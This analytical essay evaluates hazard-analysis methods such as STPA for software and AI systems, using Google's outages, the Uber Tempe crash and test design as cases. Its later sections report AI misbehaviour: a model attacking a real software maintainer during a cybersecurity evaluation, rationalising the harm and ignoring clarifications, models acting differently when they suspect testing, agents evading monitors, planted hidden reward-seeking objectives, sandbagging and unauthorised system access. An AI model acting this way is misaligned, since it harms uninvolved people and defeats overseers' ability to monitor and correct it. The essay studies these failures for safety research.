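The conference tutorial *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) dates Google's first use of STPA to 2020. An early pilot took two engineers five months of part-time work. In *STPA at Google* (2021), Falzone and Thomas judged that finding the same defects at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* gives two versions of this quotation, and the second has "at least 4 other major incidents". "Other" may mean that the engineers started from an incident they already knew about. John Thomas also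 took part in EPRI's test.

This judgement is much weaker evidence than a blind test, because the two engineers had probably heard about the company's major outages, and the people reporting the pilot also judged its success. The hit rate is also unknown without the total number of major incidents in the period. Four would be a hit rate of 80% if the system had five incidents, but 20% if it had 20. Preventing the incidents would also have required somebody to fix each defect in time, as well as find it.

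*The demon of the gaps*, a Surfing Complexity blog post on software reliability, criticises judging a tool by how many past incidents it would have prevented. Managers who are told "20%" expect about 20% better availability. The post recommends thinking of reliability work as improving the odds instead. That seems right for hazard analysis too, since next year's incidents will have different causes from last year's.

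*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (2024), an article by Falzone and Treynor Sloss for the computing association USENIX, describes one outage in detail. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running.) Google has a program that tracks how much computing capacity each internal service uses and cuts the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. In 2021 the program received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low and calculated a quota to match. The program had a built-in delay of several weeks so that people could object, but nobody was warned. The cut took effect and caused a significant outage.

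Falzone and Treynor Sloss apply STPA to this program before they describe the outage. They ask when cutting a quota would be unsafe and what could make the program do it, and they write that a scenario in which the usage figure was too low "quickly jumped out". That scenario would be obvious to anyone who knew about the outage, and they say that Google wasn't looking for this hazard at the time. The example therefore illustrates how STPA directs attention to feedback, but it doesn't test whether analysts would have found the problem beforehand.

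A better example is a program that Google had not yet built, which Klein describes in Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. Google Maps receives files that list closed roads. The planned program would compare each new file with the previous one and add or remove closures on the map to match the differences. Suppose the second file adds 25th Street, but the map update fails. The third file also lists 25th Street, so the program finds no difference and never retries the update. Drivers keep getting directions down a closed street. The program treats the previous file as if it were the map, much as the acid tank's controller treats a stored level as if it were the real one.

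Reviewers had already approved this design when Klein asked the developers for an hour and a half of their time. They found about three gaps in it during that session. Klein and colleagues estimate that the analysis took 26 engineer-hours, and that fixing the design later would have taken months.

This is stronger evidence than the judgement about four incidents, because anyone can follow the three files and see that the flaw is real. The tutorial's claim that an incident "never happened" because of STPA is harder to support. Testing might have exposed the flaw, or an engineer might have noticed the first missing street and fixed the program before anything serious happened. The scenario also begins with a failed update, although Klein and colleagues say that no component failed. As with the leaking steam valve, an FMEA team could have written "update fails" and traced the effects.

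Google's other claims are broader and harder to check. *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* (Klein, 2025) says that using STPA during design has "prevented major incidents". The USENIX article reports hundreds of scenarios, with each analysis taking some engineer-weeks, but doesn't say how many scenarios described real problems. According to the programme entry for *STPA for Software Systems*, Barroso alone has applied STPA and its companion method for analysing accidents to dozens of internal systems over five years. If the analyses have dates, Google could calculate a hit rate by listing every later incident in those systems and counting how many an analysis had identified beforehand.

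In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus recalls that Google engineers learning STPA found the Mars Polar Lander interesting but couldn't see how it applied to pure software until they saw examples from Google's own systems. Missing or wrong feedback came up repeatedly, because developers tend to design commands carefully and give less thought to feedback. So the kind of flaw that STPA helps people find in plants seems to occur in ordinary software too, and analysts can find it there, though how often they do is as unclear as it is for plants.

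### What changes with a trained model

An analyst can find the road closure flaw in a design document because the document describes what the program will do with each file. The documents for a trained model describe its data, structure, training objective and test results, but usually not what it will do with a particular input. Its developers may not know either until they run the model on that input.

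How much this matters depends on the model. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three systems. One uses linear regression to warn doctors of possible sepsis in premature babies. Another sets insulin doses automatically through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The third is a text-to-image generator of the kind artists use for storyboards. They found that STPA's steps apply to all three but need adapting for opacity, autonomy and complex outputs, which vary a good deal between the systems. Linear regression multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results, so an analyst can read the entire rule even though the weights came from data.

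The three systems also differ in how easily analysts can list their commands. An insulin program can only change the dose, so its commands would fit in a table like the one for the governor valve, but a coding agent's commands would not. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses the use of such an agent inside a generic AI company. Its diagram has three controllers: the safety team, a software engineer and the agent. The safety team's command to stop the agent suits STPA well, and the paper describes giving it too late as a hazardous control action. But the agent's own command amounts to "change the code", which could mean correcting a spelling mistake or deleting a database. Analysts have to sort such changes into a few groups, and they can easily miss a danger hidden by the grouping.

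Finding a cause that someone can fix is harder still. Holthaus writes that STPA narrows the search from millions of lines of code to a few hundred, and that its scenarios point to the lines responsible. In a large neural network, a bad output comes from a great many numbers set by training, not from particular lines of code. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, note that the root cause may lie in the data, the training process or the model's structure, and that watching the system in operation may not reveal it. They propose DeepSTPA, a version of STPA that adds control loops for each stage of development and breaks the model into its layers.

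The development loops seem the more useful half of this proposal, because people make decisions about data and can change them. Naming a layer is less helpful unless an engineer knows what to do about it. To test DeepSTPA, Qi and colleagues compared its diagram of an emergency braking system with one from an earlier STPA. They reasoned that modelling more control actions could lead analysts to more hazardous ones. That is plausible, but the comparison measures how much the analysts considered, not how many real causes they found.

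The cooling system shut itself off on every attempt to start it, so the engineers could study the failure. Many learned systems also give the same output every time for the same input, including any linear regression with fixed weights. But a language model usually picks its words partly at random, and an agent's early choices affect what it does later. Suppose an agent issues a dangerous command in one run out of 200. Testers would have about a 61% chance (0.995^100) of not seeing the command in 100 runs, and would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This is a bigger problem for confirming a hazard than for identifying one, because an analyst can identify a hazardous command without knowing how often it will occur.

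Some methods assume steady behaviour. Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in which analysts look for ways that ordinary variation in several activities can combine to cause harm. FRAM assumes that technology itself varies little, and the researchers had to override that assumption for the AI agent.

The last assumption is that the system stays the same between analysis and use. Plants change too, but when an engineer replaces a valve, other engineers can usually see which parts of the analysis to revisit. When an AI company replaces a model, the system's behaviour may change abruptly while its diagram stays the same. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the monitoring may then still be suited to the old model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* gives smaller examples from an AI tool for safety analysis, such as two documents being attributed to different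 model versions without anyone being told, or the tool's rules changing between runs. In the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Missy Cummings, of George Mason University, calls AI maintenance a major and often overlooked risk, because these systems need continual updates and clean new data.

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, offer a way to judge how serious such changes are. They studied software that alters itself during use, and divided the alterations into four types:

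- The change doesn't affect safety.
- The software chooses from a fixed set of options, and engineers have shown in advance that each is safe in all conditions.
- The options are fixed, but each is safe only in certain conditions, which the software has to check before it switches.
- Engineers cannot list the options in advance or cannot show that they are safe, so someone or something has to assess each one during operation.

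When a company swaps in a new model, the problem resembles the fourth type, although the software isn't self-adaptive in this sense. Nobody could have analysed the new model's behaviour before it existed. An STPA from last year can still show that an operator needs a stop button, but it isn't evidence that this year's model is safe without one.

### Flaws around the model and flaws inside it

The five assumptions mostly hold for the people, programs and procedures around a model, but mostly fail for the model itself. It therefore helps to separate flaws in the model from flaws in what surrounds it.

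Flaws around the model look much like the industrial ones. In the company that Carlucci and colleagues describe, a monitoring system examines the agent's work only after a session ends, so its risk score, like the signal from the limit switch, may arrive too late, after a reviewer has approved the code. The reviewer also sees the agent's explanation along with the code and may check only whether the two match, not whether the code is safe. Pressure for productivity can conflict with safety, for example when managers keep granting exceptions to the agent's permissions. Published frameworks name someone who can expand the agent's use but nobody who can restrict it, though the researchers accept that companies may have such a person and not say so.

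A method could identify any of these in advance, in enough detail to act on. For example, an engineer who reads "The reviewer can approve code before the risk score arrives" can see the problem and hold the code until the score arrives, without knowing how the model works.

For flaws inside the model, suppose the owners of the acid tank replace its controller with a trained one. These examples are invented:

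| Flaw | What happens | What analysts could write beforehand | What they would probably not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected generalisation | In the training records, filling the tank always took 40 minutes, so the model learned to stop the pump by time. A faster pump then fills the tank in 30 | The controller may overfill the tank if the pump is faster than in the records | The model relies on time and ignores the level |
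| Unintended objective | The designers rewarded the model for avoiding high-level alarms. It learned to pump hardest while the alarm system restarts each night | The reward counts alarms instead of measuring the level, so the model may avoid alarms and still overfill the tank | The restart gives it a way to do this |
| Sensitivity to inputs | The model reads the level from a camera image, and a patch of glare changes its reading from 95% to 35% | Poor light may cause a wrong reading, so the controller may keep pumping | Which patterns of light cause the error |

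All three flaws lead to the same hazardous control action, in which the controller keeps pumping when the tank is full. A block diagram would show none of them, only a box labelled "controller" with a level reading going in and a pump command coming out. An FMEA might have a row for "controller gives wrong output", and a HAZOP team would again identify the deviation "more level".

The third column is still useful because each entry names a condition that engineers can test, and the second identifies a reward they can change before training. An entry such as "the model may behave unexpectedly" would be too vague to earn any credit. But analysts can write specific entries only if they examine the training records, the reward and the camera, which a diagram of the finished plant leaves out.

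A flaw inside the model can therefore sometimes have a cause that analysts can find outside it. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) found a possible cause of this kind when they used FMEA and STPA to analyse the preparation of data for text-to-image models. One step removes text that isn't English, but it could also remove new English words or words that only some social groups use. A model trained on the remaining data might then draw poor pictures for artists from those groups. The analysts needed no details of the model to predict this, and an engineer would know which filter to check.

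Analysts can also recommend a safeguard that works even if nobody knows what the flaw is. The tank's float switch would stop the pump whether the model had misread the camera or learned the wrong rule. This is a strong argument for analysing the whole system. It is less reassuring for a coding agent, because no device that simple can detect harmful code, and reviewers and monitoring programs make mistakes.

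An unintended objective can cause a further problem if the model's behaviour adapts to the safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues note that FRAM assumes people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions, and that an agent strategically avoiding its monitors would violate this assumption. STPA analysts can include a scenario in which the agent evades a monitor. But valves and switches don't change their behaviour to avoid monitoring, so success with them is little evidence that analysts will think of the right evasion scenario.

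### Has anyone scored an analysis of a learned system?

Researchers have published many hazard analyses of machine learning systems. Qi and colleagues searched for papers that combined STPA with machine learning, found 144, and kept the 31 that really dealt with both. Self-driving vehicles were the most common subject. All 31 papers produced safety requirements, and a few also produced test cases or new designs. Only two modelled the development process as well as operation, so most could not have traced a flaw to the training data. Qi and colleagues list no scores against real failures among the papers' outputs.

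*Beyond the ML Model* came closer. Rismani and colleagues held workshops with 15 artists, interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate these models, and then analysed data preparation, the combination of several models in one product, and artists' use of it. Each FMEA or STPA took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. For data preparation, the FMEA listed 22 failure modes and the STPA 22 hazardous control actions. The STPA also covered communication between teams, such as one team sending its filtering requirements too late for another to use them.

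The researchers then checked whether each problem had already appeared in research or the media. Some had, including sexual images of people who had not consented. But the analysts could have read about these problems beforehand, and they had no answer key, so the matches don't give a hit rate. The researchers did not confirm the problems that seemed new, such as the one with the filter for English words. They call the work a proof of concept and say that expert safety engineers could improve it.

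Their 2024 study had better access to developers. For the insulin program, the lead author met two reinforcement learning researchers monthly for eight months. But developers were still working on the insulin and sepsis systems, so neither had a record of failures in use to compare with the findings. The study's conclusions came from the research team's reflections on its own use of STPA. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) had also examined FMEA and STPA as ways to manage the risks of machine learning.

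More recent work has moved towards the most capable models. Mylius applied STPA to a proposed set of safeguards for an AI agent and found causal factors that an unstructured analysis might miss, but did not compare them with real failures. Ayvali (2025) described the use of STPA across AI development more broadly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cites both as demonstrations and adds a set of AI-related prompts to help analysts think of causes. Diemert and Weber tested their version on three systems from the research literature and concluded that people could apply it. A demonstration can show that the steps make sense for a new kind of system, but not how many of the real causes the analysts missed.

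Carlucci and colleagues are unusually direct about this limit. They worked from public documents and have not confirmed that any of the hazards they identified occur in practice, and they say other analysts would plausibly have identified different ones. They also report dropping some patterns that turned out to be unrealistic or to be ordinary software quality problems. But they set aside fault trees, HAZOP and FMEA for methodological reasons, without trying them on the same company, so their work doesn't show that STPA would find more than those methods.

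### Whether to use these methods now

The main reasons to use these methods now are that they take little time and that some of their findings are easy to check. Rismani and colleagues' six analyses of text-to-image systems took 60 to 72 hours in total, excluding the interviews and workshops. If an analyst says that nobody receives a warning before a dangerous change takes effect, a manager can check that in an afternoon, so the finding is useful even if the method has no proven hit rate. Waiting for a proper test also has a downside, since companies are already giving AI agents access to their code.

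The case against relying on the industrial record is also strong. It contains one blind success, on an event that suited STPA, and a larger number of results from people who already knew the answer. Many people who now apply STPA to software have also changed it. Snover says in the podcast that Google had to depart from MIT's approach because commercial developers can't fix every problem as the designers of a nuclear plant would. Qi and colleagues added layers, and Rismani and colleagues wrote new guidelines. These changes may well be improvements, but a good record for the original method would not automatically apply to the new versions.

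Holthaus reports that most people who attended Google's STPA workshop enjoyed it but didn't then try the method on their own systems. An AI company that trains its staff in STPA may get fewer analyses than it expects, and they may be less expert than the published ones.

The methods seem worth using on everything around the model, as long as someone checks each finding against the real system. The more serious risk is that a company treats a completed analysis as proof that few hazards remain. If a company has 100 days for safety work, it could sensibly spend ten of them on an STPA of its monitoring, approvals and stop commands. It would be unwise to then cancel 40 days of tests on the model because the STPA found nothing wrong with it, since an STPA that shows the model as a single box could hardly find faults inside it.

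## Designing a known-failure test for a learned system

To find out what a hazard analysis misses in a learned system, testers need an event whose cause investigators have established. One of the best documented happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when an Uber self-driving test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, had recordings from the sensors, the driving software and a camera facing the operator. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses them to follow the failure almost second by second.

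### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object and treats her as stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | It classifies her as a vehicle again, still stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | It predicts that this "vehicle" will drive along the lane to the left of the SUV |
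| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | It classifies her as a stationary bicycle |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | It predicts that the bicycle will travel along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the SUV's lane, and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the SUV's path. Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second pause on braking begins |
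| 0.2 | 40.5 | The pause ends. The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software failed to predict her path. It based predictions partly on an object's earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the object's classification changed, as the pedestrian's did repeatedly. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane.

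Uber had also written special rules for emergencies, meaning situations that called for harder braking than the system's normal limits. The software first waited one second, without warning the operator, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If braking as hard as the limits allowed would then prevent the collision, it did so. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

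The operator was supposed to make up for these limitations. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down for five of the last six seconds. She had looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the SUV had been moving on public roads.

### Which factors made a difference

The answer key should include a factor only if the organisers estimate that the crash would probably not have happened without it. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop within these limits, so the SUV had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. By then the software had been tracking the pedestrian for more than three seconds. If it had kept her earlier positions and recognised that she was crossing, the SUV could probably have stopped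 in time.

Removing only the one-second pause would have helped much less. The SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began, and because the braking had to build up gradually, the speed at impact would have fallen only to the low or mid 30s. Without the braking limits, the SUV would have needed about 21 metres to stop, plus whatever distance it covered while the brakes responded. The limits therefore seem to have mattered more than the pause.

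Volvo used simulation to test another factor, the SUV's original Volvo emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its emergency braking switched on. The SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors, but it changed one factor and kept the rest of the event nearly the same.

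Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have identified the pedestrian and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). But Uber had changed several things by then, so we can't tell from this claim which change would have been enough.

### The answer key

NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. An answer key with only that entry would give full marks to "the operator may be distracted". NTSB also listed contributing factors, including Uber's risk assessment and its oversight of operators, and its technical findings supply the rest of a longer key:

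| Type | Causal factor | Could analysts have found it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The software may keep changing its classification of a person pushing a bicycle and never settle on "pedestrian" | Partly. They could name the situation but not know how the software would classify the person |
| Programmed logic | Each change of classification discards the object's earlier positions, so the software may not predict that a person is crossing | Yes, from the rules for predicting paths |
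| Programmed logic | If braking within the limits can't prevent a collision, the software doesn't brake hard | Yes, from the emergency rules |
| Programmed logic | The software waits one second in an emergency without warning the operator | Yes, from the emergency rules |
| Programmed logic | Uber's system switches off Volvo's emergency braking and doesn't fully replace it | Yes, from the description of how the two systems interact |
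| Operator monitoring | A lone operator can look away for several seconds and nothing raises an alarm | Yes, from the staffing plan and the description of the cameras |
| Company safety management | Managers rarely check the recordings of operators | Only if the packet includes records of such checks |
| Company safety management | The company doesn't adequately assess the risks of the software's known limitations | Probably not from design documents |

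The pause on braking is a borderline entry because the crash would probably have happened without it. The organisers could keep it and mark it as mainly affecting the crash's severity.

The perception entry in the table describes what the software may do but not why, because NTSB's account leaves the reason unclear. NTSB explains that the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the design didn't consider jaywalkers, which sounds like a design decision. But NTSB also says the software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. This entry is the most likely to concern learned behaviour, since classifiers of this kind usually learn from labelled examples. Most of the other entries describe rules that somebody wrote or decisions that managers made. A team could therefore score well on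 this key without finding anything about the trained part of the system, so the organisers should report a separate hit rate for each type of factor.

### The packet and the findings

The information packet could contain the following, all dated before the crash:

- the specifications for the sensors, object classification, path prediction and emergency braking
- the document explaining how Uber's system interacts with Volvo's
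- the instructions for operators, and the plan to use one operator per vehicle where there had been two
- maps and photographs of the test routes
- records of earlier crashes and incidents

The route material matters because the wide median beside the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a path, with signs telling people not to cross there. An analyst who saw photographs of it could easily predict that some people would cross anyway. The crash records could instead lead analysts to concentrate on collisions from behind. Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle had hit the test vehicle from behind, which makes the worry about unnecessary hard braking look reasonable. The organisers should still include the crash records, because Uber had this information at the time.

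Whoever writes the packet shouldn't base it on the NTSB's account, which explains the loss of tracking history at length. Uber's own specification may have covered this in one sentence among hundreds of pages. The cut-off date also excludes Uber's later changes, such as keeping the tracking history after a reclassification and putting a second operator back in the vehicle.

This finding would count as a hit:

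> If the software reclassifies a person who is crossing the road, it loses the person's earlier positions. It may then treat the person as stationary or as moving along the lane, and brake too late.

An engineer who read that the system discards a pedestrian's earlier positions would keep them, as Uber later did. "The perception system may fail to detect a pedestrian" is too vague to count as identifying the failure. It would also point the engineer to the wrong repair, since the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and a better sensor would not have stopped the system from discarding her earlier positions.

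### Why Tempe can't be a blind test

Anyone who works on self-driving vehicles has probably heard of this crash, and the training data of current language models very likely include the NTSB's account. The organisers could change the city and the make of the car, but a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road in front of a test vehicle would still be recognisable, and removing the bicycle would remove part of the failure.

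The crash is still useful as a practice event for judges, and it can show analysts how much detail a finding needs.

A company could use its own near misses for the blind test. When an Uber operator took over from the software, a tablet in the vehicle showed two icons, one for a potentially hazardous situation and the other for unusual software behaviour in a non-hazardous situation. Records like these can supply many events unknown outside the company, with sensor data for each. Someone would still have to establish the causes, and operators probably don't mark every event.

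### Establishing a cause when the failure is a model's behaviour

The NTSB could explain much of the Tempe crash by comparing the software's written rules with its log. A trained model has no such rules, but investigators can rerun it under changed conditions and see whether its behaviour changes.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, did this after an incident in July 2026. Its staff were testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model attempted an attack on a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. The model had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise, so a simple explanation is that it had the facts wrong.

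Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation. A model working on a long task periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before a key step and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, indicating in various ways that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue the task from each version in a simulation with no internet access, running it 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

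With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued the task, it still went on with the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

A lack of information about the target is a poor explanation, since supplying that information made no difference. The lack of an explicit prohibition looks much more like a causal factor, at least in the simulation. But it isn't a complete explanation, because 3 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 30%.

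### What the replays add

AISI first noticed the incident through unusual data transfers leaving its systems, and then looked at what the models had done. The replays suggest that telling the model more clearly who was real would have achieved very little. Someone who only read the records could have seen the word "personas", concluded that a mistaken belief was the root cause, and proposed that repair. AISI could test the repair without putting anyone at risk, but NTSB had no comparable way to repeat the Tempe crash 25 times with one thing changed.

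Before a test, an analyst might reasonably describe a situation to a model and ask whether some action would be acceptable. Mythos 5 could have correctly said no and then taken the action anyway. A packet can include a model's answers to such questions, but analysts shouldn't treat them as a specification of what the model will do.

More than one model showed a gap between its answers and its behaviour. Across ten models and 2,250 runs, 42% of the runs continued the attack or prepared to. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, they found a clear gap in only three of the seven models they compared.

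### What the replays leave unexplained

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs. Anthropic also ran replays of the most serious run, starting immediately before a key step. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, gives the results as 83% for Mythos 5 and between 0% and 13% for three other models. These rates are for a model already in a bad situation, so they reveal little about how it got there. To find that out, investigators would need to compare the nine runs with the other 34 and start replays from much earlier points.

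Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 other simulated scenarios to check whether the behaviour was peculiar to one record. Mythos 5 reached the last stage of an unsanctioned attack in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for the next highest model. This result makes it seem less likely that the incident was an accident of one long session, although every scenario involved a cybersecurity challenge.

A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is in a simulation. In those scenarios, the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so the researchers left the model out of their main analysis of the incident. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in the replays. Anthropic may have fixed the problem, or Opus 5.5 may have behaved well because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues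 say they can't confidently distinguish between these explanations.

A replay also can't show what in training led to the failure. The researchers suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for completing tasks, and so favoured reasoning that made the next step seem acceptable. As evidence, they list 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. This is suggestive, but the people judging the arguments knew that the maintainer was real, so they could easily have overlooked weak arguments for that conclusion. The researchers also describe their evidence about training as indirect, because they didn't have the details of how Anthropic trained the model. An answer key could therefore include "the model may continue even when it has evidence that the target is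 real", but not yet what in training produced this behaviour.

Other causes lay outside the model and can be found without a replay. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. The Record quotes it as saying that its "evaluation design choices and specific configurations" had enabled the incident to some degree. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this incident with others at AI companies and says the common failure was a lack of monitoring. If organisers built a known-failure test from the incident, the packet they gave analysts would be AISI's test plan from before July 2026. An analyst who wrote "The model can contact real people, and nobody is watching while it runs" would score a hit, and could do so without knowing anything about Mythos 5. AISI (2026) now says that a test environment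 must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### Planting a flaw

Few real failures come with enough evidence to establish their cause, so some researchers create a flaw themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to seek high scores from the automatic graders used in training, even by exploiting the graders' mistakes, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the model had been trained. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

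Access may have made the difference, but only one team worked without it, and that team could have been weaker or unlucky. Three successes out of four are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

In December 2025, AISI published a similar exercise that evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The auditors could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the ordinary ones, so the earlier success doesn't mean that auditors will find every planted flaw.

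Planted flaws are useful because the organisers know the main answer in advance and nobody can learn it from news reports. The organisers can also produce as many flawed models as their resources allow, and include models with no planted flaw to help measure false alarms.

But these teams were examining a finished model, so they could try an input, see what happened and try another. Hazard analysts often work before there is anything to run, and have to predict the flaw from a plan. A team that is excellent at finding flaws through experiments could still be poor at predicting them.

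Organisers could test prediction by giving analysts the plan for a model, including its training data, reward and intended use, and collecting their findings before training the model. Suppose ten plans describe controllers for the acid tank, and five include the reward that counts alarms. The analysts would predict which controllers would overfill the tank, and the organisers would then train all ten and check. The organisers couldn't write the full answer key in advance, because they wouldn't know what each model would learn. They would have to fix the tests and the matching rule beforehand, and have someone who hasn't read the findings record each model's failures.

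### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Unlike the cause of a real accident, a planted flaw has to be one that somebody has already thought of. If the people who plant flaws and the teams that look for them have read the same papers, the teams will do well on familiar problems, but the test won't reveal problems that neither group has imagined.

Planted flaws are probably also simpler than natural ones. The hidden objective in the study by Marks and colleagues fits in one sentence, and the researchers trained the model specifically to pursue it. The behaviour of Mythos 5 appeared in only some runs, and investigators who had the model's reasoning and thousands of replays still offer only a hypothesis about its origin. A flaw like that is harder to find and score. But someone who plants a flaw may also train the model to conceal it, which could make it harder to find than most natural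 ones.

Organisers can make a planted flaw more natural by planting only its cause and letting training produce the flaw. They might use a faulty reward or leave night-time images out of the training data, without deciding how the model should behave as a result. The study of hidden objectives partly did this, because its model also exploited grading mistakes that the researchers had never rewarded it for exploiting. Testers could then compare teams' hit rates on these flaws with their hit rates on real events. Until someone makes that comparison, a high score on planted flaws is better evidence that a team can find planted flaws than that it can foresee accidents.

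### Looking for events in incident databases

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather reports of harm involving AI, largely from the press. A news story can show that something happened, but showing why usually takes logs, code or a replay, and someone willing to publish the results. Probably only a small minority of entries therefore establish a cause well enough for an answer key. An organiser could estimate the share by having two people independently sort 100 random entries by whether the cause is demonstrated, only asserted, or not given.

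Press accounts can also misstate the cause of a failure, even after a careful investigation. Kumari writes that Mythos 5 continued "despite recognising that its actions could harm a real person". In AISI's replays, the researchers compared the model's behaviour in the task with its answers to separate questions. They also examined the reasoning of several models in runs that continued the attack, and found explicit thoughts about harm in only 11% to 57% of those runs, depending on the model. A database entry based on the article could record the cause as knowing disregard for a real person, which is more than the evidence supports.

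Few events in a database may be usable. Of 1,000 entries, for example, investigators might have published detailed accounts of 60, with strong evidence for the cause in 25 of those and design documents from before the event available for eight of the 25. Those eight will tend to be the most famous, so the database would be more useful for suggesting kinds of failure to look for than for supplying a blind test.

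Developers' own records are a better source, if a company is willing to search them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, which found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed a set of records from tests that also had internet access, and a fourth incident was in that set. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million for a model to review, and the review identified only the same four incidents as serious.

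The four incidents are not independent. All happened in evaluations that the same partner built, where a configuration error connected the models to the internet although their instructions said they had no access. An analyst who wrote "the test environment may be connected to the internet by mistake" would have identified a cause of all four incidents, but this should count as one hit.
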